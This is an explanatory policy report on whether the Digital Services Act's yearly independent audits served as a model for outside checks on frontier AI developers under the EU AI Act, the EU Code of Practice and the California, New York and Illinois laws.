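# Digital Services Act audits as a model for EU and US rules on frontier AI developers

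## How a Digital Services Act audit works, and which AI laws are compared with it

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's 2022 law on online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines. Larger services have more duties, and the heaviest apply to very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which the law defines as services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires the companies that run these services to pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance with the DSA every year.

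Since 2024, lawmakers in the EU and several US states have written rules for developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Some of these rules include a check by outsiders. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement that looks much like the DSA's. It is hard to tell whether the DSA influenced it. Companies have long paid outside accountants to audit their books every year, so Illinois legislators could have borrowed the idea from financial auditing without knowing about Article 37 of the DSA.

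### Who undergoes an audit, and why

The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each very large service by a formal decision. Article 33, in the text that the Council of the European Union published before the law's signature, sets the threshold at 45 million average monthly users. This is a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by 5% or more. A service that stays below the threshold for a full year loses its designation. The Commission's original proposal, *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act)* (2020), justified stricter treatment of very large platforms by their particular impact on the economy and society.

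Lawmakers wanted an audit because platforms had spent a decade publishing reports that nobody could check. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the practice to 2010, when Google published the first transparency report, mainly to tell users about government requests for their data. Other platforms followed. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy collected data from millions of Facebook users without their informed consent, public attention moved to how platforms police content. By 2018 and 2019 the major platforms were publishing figures on that as well. But each company used its own categories and outsiders had no access to the underlying data, so if a platform reported that it had removed most of the hate speech on its service, readers could not confirm the number or compare it with a rival's.

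Voluntary remedies did not close the gap. Civil society groups wrote the Santa Clara Principles, a baseline for honest reporting, but could not enforce them. Meta's Oversight Board reviews only a tiny fraction of the company's moderation decisions. The DSA's drafters therefore based the audit on "the need to ensure verification by independent experts" in recital 92, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

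People who called for such audits often pointed to finance. Zornetta explains that a financial auditor examines a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious activity rather than reviewing every transaction, and a platform auditor could likewise examine the processes that produce the published numbers. She notes that the analogy is imperfect because accountants work with standards that took decades to develop, whereas platform auditors began with no common metrics. Zornetta read the first published audit reports, which covered nineteen services, and found significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their reporting duties, even though the law now required them to report. This is decent evidence that compulsory reports need checking, provided the auditors judged correctly.

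### One audit cycle

The cycle starts with the company's own work. At least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service. Article 34 lists them:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to elections, civic debate and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

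The company has to consider how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and data handling contribute to these risks. Then, under Article 35, it must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. It might adjust its recommender algorithm, process complaints about illegal posts faster, or verify users' ages.

Next the company hires an auditor at its own expense. The audit regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), sets detailed rules for this and the following steps. The company must first check that the auditor meets the legal conditions on independence and expertise. It may hire several organisations together, since one firm may not know enough about both recommender algorithms and fundamental rights. The two sides sign a written agreement that lists every obligation the auditor will examine, sets a timetable,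 names contact points for data requests and sets a procedure for disputes. The auditor attaches the agreement to the final report, where readers can see its terms. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta cites, calls this a "cooperative" audit, because the company commissions and pays for it, and contrasts it with an "adversarial" one.

First, the company gives the auditor a description of its internal controls for each obligation, which are the processes and tests it uses to monitor and ensure its own compliance. It also provides its past and present measurements, the benchmarks it uses to decide whether it complies, and an explanation of its decision-making structures and algorithmic systems. The benchmarks are important because many DSA obligations are broad, and "effective" mitigation could mean almost anything without a specific measure. For instance, a platform might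 consider its duty to act on complaints met if its moderators handle a given share of them within a day. The auditor bases the audit criteria, the standard against which it judges each obligation, on the company's benchmarks.

Auditing firms had concerns about that arrangement before the first audits began. The memorandum accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), the version of the audit regulation that the Commission sent to the other EU institutions, summarises 44 replies to a public consultation. The firms wrote that they would find it hard to set criteria independently if neither the companies nor third parties provided benchmarks. They feared that results might not be comparable and that their own independence might suffer. Some respondents suggested that third parties could set the criteria instead, possibly through formal standards.

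After receiving the package, the auditor estimates its audit risk, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. The estimate has three components. Inherent risk is the chance of non-compliance due to the nature of the service and the obligation. For example, a video app popular with children has a higher inherent risk of breaching the duty to protect minors than a hotel-booking site does. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to catch an error or omission in the information it provides. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. The higher the inherent and control risks, the more evidence the auditor needs.

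For every obligation, the auditor must then test and analyse the company's controls and analyse whether the company complied. It must also test compliance directly wherever it has reasonable doubts or thinks such tests are necessary. These tests can involve recalculating a platform's published accuracy figures, trying out a system in a simulated environment, or deliberately trying to make it fail. The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence in its conclusion.

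The auditor gives a verdict on each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative verdict makes the overall opinion on the company's compliance negative. If the overall opinion is anything other than "positive", the audit report must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The company then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report that says what it will do and justifies any refusal to follow a recommendation. The company sends the reports to the Commission and to the national regulator where it is established, and publishes them with confidential passages removed. Officials use an audit as one source of information among several when they supervise and enforce the law, and a positive opinion does not bind them.

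Suppose the Commission notifies a company on 1 January that its platform counts as very large. The special duties apply four months later, from 1 May. The first risk assessment is due that day, and the first audited period begins. The auditor must finish its report within a year of that date. If the company receives the report on 30 April and it is not positive, the company has until the end of May to adopt its implementation report and until the end of July to publish both reports. The next audited period begins where the previous one ended.

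Any law that orders an audit has to settle who must have one done and how often, what the auditor examines, and against which criteria. It also has to settle who may act as auditor, what access the auditor gets, what form the conclusion takes, who receives the report, and whether a poor result has consequences for the company. Two laws can agree on how often audits happen and whether the report is published, yet differ completely on what the auditor examines, so a general resemblance is a poor guide to how closely they match.

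### Audits and model evaluations

Writers on AI policy often confuse third-party audits with model evaluations, another kind of outside check. A third-party audit compares a company's conduct with a stated standard to determine whether the company meets it. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks, or questions about dangerous pathogens, and report how well it performed.

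Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, and promises in it to test every new model for hacking ability before release. An evaluator runs the hacking tests. An auditor checks whether the developer ran them when it said it would, whether it acted on the results as the framework requires, and whether its public account matches its internal records. The two checks can give opposite results, because a developer can keep every promise and still build a highly capable and dangerous model, or skip the tests and build a harmless one.

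An audit can include testing. The audit regulation lists a "test" among the auditor's methods and defines it to include measurements and experiments on algorithms. Under the recitals, an auditor examining chat functions that platforms build on large language models should first assess the company's controls over them, then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. Tests in an audit support a verdict on compliance, whereas testing without criteria and a verdict is an evaluation.

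The Illinois law treats third-party evaluation and auditing separately. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report stating, among other things, how far third-party evaluators were involved. Each year, an auditor must also examine the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. The EU's rules for AI developers focus more on evaluators. A DSA auditor and a European model evaluator may therefore do quite different jobs, even if both are independent outsiders with access to a company's systems.

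### The AI laws

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its category for the most capable general models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a model is presumed to belong to it if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the legislators set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers that breach them. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the models.

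Independent experts drafted the July 2025 Code of Practice in a process run by the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that signs can use the code to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter contains commitments on independent external evaluators, who test models for systemic risk.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required a yearly third-party audit, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and developers must notify the state of serious safety incidents. A developer counts as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained a model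 with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now closely resembles SB 53, though details such as the deadline for reporting incidents differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

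Illinois requires audits of large frontier developers under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Therefore, no audit under an American frontier AI law has taken place yet, and any comparison with the DSA is between published European audit reports and an Illinois requirement that has not yet taken effect.

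Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the AI Act as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks, and treats independent verification as the new element in Illinois. This is accurate for the United States but slightly understates the EU's rules. The EU's Code of Practice already includes outside evaluation of models, though an evaluation does not verify a company's compliance as an audit does.

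### Three explanations for a resemblance

An AI law may share a feature with the DSA because its drafters took it from the DSA and left a record of doing so. The two laws may also match without any such record, or both may have copied something older, most plausibly the rules for auditing company accounts.

Borrowing is easiest to establish when it is documented by a reference to the DSA in the law itself, in an official memorandum or committee analysis, or in a statement by someone who drafted the text. The reference has to concern the DSA's audits, since a law can cite the DSA for a definition without borrowing its audit rules. Under a bill in the Illinois General Assembly other than SB 315, a developer whose safety protocol was substantially similar to what the bill requires could satisfy one of its provisions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56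 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The citation shows that the drafters knew the European rules, but they used those rules as an alternative route to compliance rather than copying their content, and the law they cited was the AI Act, not the DSA.

Dougherty (2026), reporting on the signing for Capitol News Illinois, describes Illinois's SB 315 as based on similar bills from California and New York. Levi and colleagues likewise find that it generally tracks those two states' laws, except for the audit. The audit's origin is less clear because it is the one large element that Illinois could not have taken from the laws enacted in those states. It could have come from an abandoned bill such as SB 1047.

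When two laws share a feature and no record explains why, the strength of the match as evidence of borrowing depends on how unusual the feature is. Yearly independent audits at the company's expense are so common that finding them in both laws is almost no evidence. The DSA's more unusual provisions would count for much more. For example, its audits also cover commitments the company made voluntarily under codes of conduct, and the company must justify in writing, within a month, each recommendation it rejects. If several such provisions appeared together in an American bill, coincidence would be hard to believe. Dates matter too, because the Commission's proposal, published in December 2020, already included an audit article. Even then, the provisions could have been invented independently, since platform regulators and AI legislators both faced companies that reported on themselves with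 nobody able to check.

A common source is a serious possibility because the DSA itself borrowed from finance. In *Proposed EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, written while the law was still a draft, Schindler (2021) observed that its audit mirrored those of other industries, especially finance. He objected that it neither required companies to change auditors every several years nor separated auditing from consulting, and cited the collapses of Enron and Wirecard to show why both safeguards were needed. The final text has a version of both. It lets a company use the same auditor for at most ten consecutive years, and according to the European Parliament's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* (2014), ten years is also the normal maximum in the EU's law on auditing banks, insurers and listed companies. The match is probably not a coincidence, since the number is fairly arbitrary.

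If an AI law shares wording or rules with accounting that the DSA lacks, that would suggest it drew on accounting directly and not through the DSA. Illinois's SB 315 may be an example. According to Levi and colleagues, it requires the auditor to work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards", a stock phrase of American accountancy that does not appear in Article 37 of the DSA. The review of internal controls is weaker evidence, because European and American financial auditors both carry out such reviews, as do DSA auditors. European rules could still have influenced other parts of the Illinois audit, such as the publication of the report.

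Auditors could also make the regimes more alike after they are enacted, whatever the drafters intended. In 2023, some of the large auditing organisations told the Commission that they would prefer to apply their existing standards to DSA audits. If the same firms bid for the work in Illinois, they will probably use the same manuals, and by 2028 European and American audit reports may be more alike than the two statutes.

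## Which parts of the Digital Services Act entered the AI Act

The AI Act is the best place to look for documented borrowing from the DSA. The same three EU institutions negotiated both laws, finishing the AI Act less than two years after the DSA, and the Council's working papers show what they discussed. The negotiators took over the DSA's stricter tier of obligations, its duty to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and parts of its enforcement chapter. In October 2023 they also considered independent audits of the most capable models, but the draft no longer included them by the end of November, and the final law doesn't either.

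### From the first proposal to the Parliament's text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 placed most duties on companies that build or use AI systems for particular purposes, such as screening job applicants. Companies that supplied an underlying model only had to cooperate with those companies. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble written soon after the final deal, the Commission was thinking of narrow models, such as image classifiers. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that position, a company could avoid the rules for general-purpose AI by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

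The Parliament took longer and dealt with the models directly. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). A new Article 28b covered "foundation models", meaning models that learn from broad data at scale and can be adapted to many tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). The final law calls them general-purpose AI models.

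Article 28b would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have had to use appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts". Experts were only an example, so a provider could have chosen another method. The experts would have helped test and analyse the model but would not have judged the company's compliance, so their work would have been outside evaluation and not an audit.

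### The October 2023 note

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and led the search for a compromise with the Parliament. On 17 October it sent the member states' ambassadors a paper titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023) to prepare for the next round of talks. The first section of the paper's Annex II sketches rules for foundation models and their supervision as ideas for discussion, without draft legal wording.

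Every provider of a foundation model would have had to document the model and evaluate it with standardised tools. The Presidency wanted more from providers of "very capable" models, which it proposed to identify mainly by the computing power used in training. Before release, these models would have had to go through regular external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. A new AI Office would have vetted the testers and received their results. Those providers would also have needed a system to assess and mitigate risks, including systemic ones.

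After release, the Office would have organised regular "compliance controls" by independent auditors or researchers. The Presidency listed "defining audit procedures and modalities" among the Office's tasks. The controls would have been third-party audits in the full sense, since the auditors would have compared a company's conduct with its legal duties.

The Spanish plan was still quite different from a DSA audit. Under the DSA the company chooses the auditor, whereas the Spanish plan put the regulator in charge. The plan's controls for very capable models were also narrower. They would have checked compliance with transparency obligations, which were mostly about documentation, while a DSA auditor also judges whether a platform's measures against its risks are adequate.

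The Presidency wanted a register of "vetted red-testers", explicitly modelled on the DSA's trusted flaggers. Trusted flaggers are organisations with proven expertise in spotting illegal content, and platforms must handle their reports first. The Presidency also proposed housing the AI Office inside the Commission, like the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission's technical unit for DSA enforcement. The Office could then draw on the Centre's expertise and on other EU facilities "for tasks like auditing and testing".

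The Presidency also proposed extra duties, including external red-teaming, for widely used systems built on foundation models. It suggested a threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, the latter borrowed from the DSA's threshold for very large platforms. Both figures were in square brackets, which mark points still open. A levy on the providers of the most capable models and the most widely used systems could have paid for the Office's extra staff, much as the largest platforms pay the Commission a supervisory fee under the DSA.

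The October note is therefore good evidence that Council officials consulted the DSA when they designed outside scrutiny for AI models. It is weaker evidence that they drew on the DSA's yearly audit, because they did not connect the compliance controls with Article 37.

### The November compromise and the final text

Six weeks later, most of the outside scrutiny was gone. On 28 November the Presidency sent the ambassadors a second note under the same title, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), this time with draft articles that it described as containing "only very limited obligations".

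A provider of a model with systemic risk would have had four extra duties: to help the Commission draw up codes of practice, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. The text no longer included external red-teaming, the register of vetted testers or compliance controls by independent auditors. It also dropped the tier for widely used systems and its figure of 45 million users. It no longer mentioned the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, and a recital referred only to "structures built up" to enforce other EU laws. Outside testing remained in an annex on technical documentation, which required a provider to describe any internal or external adversarial testing it had done.

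The negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023. They lowered the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and limited the duty to evaluate models, which had covered all providers, to those in the top tier. The rules became Articles 51 to 56 of the final law, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Articles 51 and 52 govern which models belong to the top tier, called models with systemic risk. Articles 53 and 54 contain duties for providers of general-purpose models, Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and Article 56 covers codes of practice.

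| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has stricter duties | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Models with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| How they enter the tier | The Commission designates the service | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks, or the Commission designates the model |
| How a company objects | It goes to court | It can first argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk |
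| Risk duties | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Codes | Codes of conduct, which the yearly audit covers | Codes of practice, which providers can use to show compliance |
| Supervisor of the top tier | The Commission | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | None |

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likewise concludes that the two tiers follow the DSA, with basic duties for all providers and more for a few. It says the right to object to designation comes instead from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on competition in digital markets. Under the DSA, Zalando and Amazon had to sue the Commission to contest their designation.

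The tiers alone are weak evidence of borrowing, because regulators in many fields are stricter with the biggest firms. The shared wording is stronger evidence. Article 56 of the DSA gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the special rules for the largest platforms, and the Council's November draft used the same words to give it those powers over general-purpose models. Article 72 of the DSA, headed "Monitoring actions", allows the Commission to "take the necessary actions to monitor the effective implementation and compliance" with the law by those platforms. The November draft had an article with the same heading and phrase. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and both passages are in the final AI Act.

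Some of the text that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act share comes from older law. Both acts let the Commission make a company's promises legally binding and then close the case. The Commission had long had that power in antitrust cases, so the AI Act's drafters could have taken it from antitrust law.

Article 72 of the DSA also lets the Commission appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it monitor a platform. This is separate from the yearly audit under Article 37, for which the company hires the auditor. The AI Act has a close counterpart to the experts appointed by the Commission, but not to the auditors hired by companies.

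### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The DSA does not define systemic risk, but Article 34 lists harms that may stem from the design, functioning or use of a service. In practice, a risk is systemic because it arises on a service that reaches about a tenth of the EU's population.

The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example into products that other companies build on the model.

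The two laws therefore lead companies to look for different risks. A typical DSA risk is a recommender system that steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm, even if the algorithm is simple, while a typical AI Act risk is a model that helps users make a biological weapon, even if only a few ask for it. The categories overlap, though, since the AI Act's recitals also mention harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content.

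The AI Act's definition of systemic risk moved closer to the DSA late in the talks. In the November draft, a systemic risk was one that could have a "serious negative impact on products, capital and services" and on society as a whole. The text under negotiation in early December instead referred to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. Article 34 of the DSA uses "actual or foreseeable negative effects" three times in its list of risks. This phrase is a better sign of borrowing than the term "systemic risk", which bankers and financial regulators had long used for the danger that one failure spreads through a whole system.

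Critics found the AI Act's version of systemic risk hard to apply. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites OpenAI's list of risks for GPT-4, which included disinformation, privacy breaches and help with weapons. Most of these risks had already appeared in smaller models, so a provider could argue that they are not "specific" to advanced capabilities. The DSA offered little help with measuring systemic risk. In a study of Russian disinformation for the Commission, researchers combined the severity of content with the size of its audience, so that very harmful content needed fewer viewers to count as systemic. That method is hard to apply to AI models, because they give answers to individual users and do not publish them.

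DSA auditors start from a list of risks in the law, but auditing firms still complained that they lacked benchmarks. An auditor of an AI developer might first have to decide which risks the law covers.

### Models built into large platforms

Some general-purpose models are built into services that the DSA already covers. Microsoft's search engine Bing, for instance, is designated as a very large service and has a chatbot that runs on a large language model. The DSA and the AI Act could then each require an assessment of the same risk.

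In its November note, the Presidency added recitals "to clarify interplay with DSA", and one of them is now recital 118 of the AI Act. When a designated platform or search engine contains a general-purpose model, the DSA's risk rules apply to the model as part of that service. The AI Act's corresponding duties then "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

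This lets EU law indirectly subject a frontier model to yearly audits. The DSA auditor checks whether the search engine's owner properly assessed and mitigated the service's risks, including those from the chatbot. But the audit is of the search engine, so if the same model also writes code for businesses through a separate product, the auditor has no reason to look at that use.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* objects that the recital's drafters seem to have assumed that the platform developed the model itself, although many companies buy access to someone else's. In that case, it is unclear whether the model's developer benefits from the platform's assessment. The paper also objects that the drafters seem to have assumed that the model is among the most capable, when a smaller one could cause the same harm on a large platform and fall outside the AI Act's rules on systemic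 risk. A week after the deal, Christel Schaldemose, the Danish member who had steered the DSA through the Parliament, formally asked the Commission whether the DSA covers AI systems that a platform offers as a service.

A recital guides interpretation but does not itself create duties, so the presumption is weaker than an exemption in an article would be. The recital still shows that the drafters saw the DSA and the AI Act as related systems of risk management. They did not write the DSA's audit into the AI Act, although they had a direct opportunity to do so.

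### Testing under Article 55 and evaluation under Article 92

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to document those tests. It also covers risk mitigation, incident reports and security, but it does not mention an auditor, an audit report or a yearly cycle.

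The article also does not specify who should run the tests. Under Recital 114, providers should conduct adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A company whose own staff do all the testing can therefore comply with the article. The Code of Practice is stricter and requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators under certain conditions.

Article 92, which is addressed to the Commission, also allows outsiders to take part in evaluating models. The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the law, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the Office. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, in which the member states sit.

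If the scientific panel suspects that a new model makes large cyberattacks much easier, it can send the Office an alert. The Office can then consult the Board and open an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry it out. The experts must meet the same conditions as panel members, including independence from AI providers. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means. The final law also mentions source code, which the November draft did not. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it.

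An Article 92 evaluation is in some ways stronger than a DSA audit, because the company neither picks nor pays the experts and the Commission decides what to examine. But an evaluation happens only when the Commission wants one, so a provider that attracts no suspicion might never face one, whereas every very large platform is audited each year. Article 92 also doesn't require the findings to be published or set a deadline for the provider to respond to them, whereas a platform has one month to answer its auditor's recommendations.

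The 2024 law allowed the Commission to use this power from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, legislators amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package meant to simplify how the rules are put into practice. An earlier version from the Council of the European Union described the changes as "targeted amendments" for "certain implementation challenges". The Commission's proposal of November 2025 mainly sought to postpone and ease the duties for high-risk AI systems, and it contained no audit duty for model providers.

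### Who wanted outside checks, and who resisted

The best-documented request for outside checks during the AI Act negotiations came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Institute urged negotiators to require foundation models to pass a third-party assessment before release. Officially approved bodies would have done the assessment with help from accredited auditors, who would have had full access to the model through its programming interface and to its data. Citing research on financial and other inspections, the Institute argued that self-assessments and audits under contract are consistently of lower quality than checks by accredited third parties or governments.

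The Institute modelled this on the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new medicines before companies can sell them. It also wanted vetted researchers to be able to study AI models from the inside, as the DSA lets them do with the largest platforms. Like the Spanish Presidency, it mentioned 45 million users as one possible threshold for extra duties. Its proposal would have been stricter than a DSA audit in one respect, because a DSA audit comes after the service is already in use. It recognised that a single check before release could miss later problems, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning, so it wanted researchers to have continued access.

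In November 2023 three large member states, France, Germany and Italy, agreed on a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, Reuters reported on 18 November. They proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, initially without sanctions. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls rules for model providers one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied issues in the negotiations. The timing is consistent with this opposition having influenced the text. The October note came before the joint paper, and the much thinner draft, which relied on codes of practice, came ten days after it. In the cover note to that draft, the Presidency wrote that it had taken into account the "most recent feedback from the delegations".

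The audits may therefore have been dropped because of a wider dispute over whether models should have binding rules at all. However, the Presidency gave no reason for dropping them in either note, and the three governments' objection was not specifically about auditors. Another possible explanation is that the Presidency thought too little was known about systemic risks to audit them. It had written in October that this knowledge was "still evolving", and an audit is hard to carry out without settled criteria.

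The drafters of the AI Act may also have seen no need for a yearly audit because the Act grew out of EU product safety law, under which manufacturers often certify their own products. The rules for models were a late addition to that structure. *The "Governance Turn" in EU Digital Policy* (Stockreiter, 2025), a study based partly on 16 interviews with Commission officials, experts and civil society representatives, finds that the EU's recent digital laws still rely largely on the traditional tools of internal market law.

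After the deal, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared the DSA's outside audit in detail with the AI Act's conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the law's requirements before it goes on sale. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most stand-alone systems. An outside "notified body" takes part mainly when other product safety laws already require one, as they do for many medical devices, and in some cases of biometric identification.

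When a notified body does take part, the AI Act is stricter than the DSA in several ways. A public authority must approve the body, while under the DSA the company checks whether its auditor qualifies. The notified body can obtain the training and test data and, on request, the trained model with its parameters. However, its certificate lasts up to five years, and a provider needs a new assessment only after a significant change to the system, so checks are less frequent than under the DSA. None of this applies to Article 55, because providers of general-purpose models do not need a notified body.

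Hartmann and colleagues were more worried about the absence of researchers and civil society. The DSA gives vetted researchers access to platform data, but the AI Act has no equivalent. They argued that outsiders often find what official checks miss. In the *Gender Shades* study, researchers with only ordinary commercial access showed that facial recognition products worked worse for darker-skinned women, and several companies then improved their products. The German payments company Wirecard passed repeated audits until investigative journalists exposed its fraud. Hartmann and colleagues conceded that outside researchers may lack money and technical knowledge, and that companies fear for their trade secrets.

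By their definitions, copying Article 37 into the AI Act would not have closed the gap. They count an audit as third-party only if the auditor has no contract with the company. A DSA auditor has one, so they classify a DSA audit as second-party. They also warn of "audit washing", in which an auditor writes a reassuring report to keep a client.

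## When the EU Code of Practice requires an outside evaluator

Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers do all their own testing, but those that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must also have independent external evaluators test each new model for every systemic risk before its release. This does not apply if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The evaluators only test the model, while a DSA auditor would check whether the company keeps its other commitments. The first two drafts of the Code came closer to requiring that kind of audit.

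### From the first draft to the final text

The independent experts who chaired the Code's working groups published three drafts for comment, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission released the final text on 10 July 2025.

| Text | What outsiders would examine | When | Exceptions |
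|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards, and possibly the safety framework | Before and after release | None listed, but the duty applied only "as appropriate" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Relevant parts of the risk assessment; a review of the framework was only encouraged | Before and after release | No sign of added risk and enough in-house expertise, or no qualified assessor found |
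| Third draft, March 2025 | The assessment of every systemic risk identified, including model tests | Before release, from 2 November 2025; researchers' access after release | A model derived from a safe one or similarly safe, or no qualified assessor found |
| Final text, July 2025 | Model evaluations for each systemic risk, including tests of safeguards | Before release, and again after some changes; researchers' access after release | A similarly safe model, or no qualified evaluator found |

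The first draft gave outside experts the widest role. They could have tested a model and assessed the provider's evidence, safeguards and safety framework. But the chairs had not decided when such an assessment was appropriate, and asked the participants. They also asked how the Code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

In December the chairs narrowed the duty. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required a signatory to use an outside assessor for a particular risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work required information sensitive for national security. If it searched in good faith and found nobody, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The chairs were responding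 both to some providers, who feared that the duty would become a system of approval before release, and to other participants, who wanted compulsory outside testing.

Two provisions of the second draft resembled a DSA audit. Under one, a signatory that disagreed with an assessor's recommendations had to say so in its Model Report, the document it sends to the AI Office about each model. Under the DSA, a platform must similarly justify rejecting an auditor's recommendation. However, the chairs presented the provision to reassure providers that they did not have to follow the assessors' recommendations, so the similarity is weak evidence that the chairs took it from the DSA.

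The other provision was a performance indicator, one of the suggested signs that a signatory was keeping a commitment. It described an external auditor who assesses whether the company followed its framework, or whether the framework was adequate, and reaches "a positive result". This would have been a third-party audit, but the indicators were optional, and the chairs deleted all of them in March after some participants read them as compulsory.

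The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) made outside assessment the default for every systemic risk that a provider identified. A provider could still avoid it by showing that its model was as safe as another, but it now needed detailed inside knowledge of the other model, which in practice ruled out most competitors' models. The chairs also dropped the expertise condition, so a provider with a similarly safe model no longer needed an assessor even if its own staff knew little about the risk. Participants still worried that there were too few assessors, and the chairs delayed the duty until November 2025 to give the market time to grow.

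The final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has no such delay. It also narrows the outsiders' task from "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" in the third draft to the evaluations alone. A risk assessment also involves working out how a model could cause harm, estimating how likely and severe the harm would be, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories now do all of this themselves, and the evaluators supply some of the evidence.

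Evaluators still assess safeguards, because the chapter's rules on model evaluations include testing whether safeguards can be bypassed. Governance is outside their task, so they have no reason to ask who in the company approved the release or whether staff followed the safety framework.

Some members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed public transparency provisions and weakened those on risk assessment, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. They also complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted the Parliament.

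### What companies and civil society wanted

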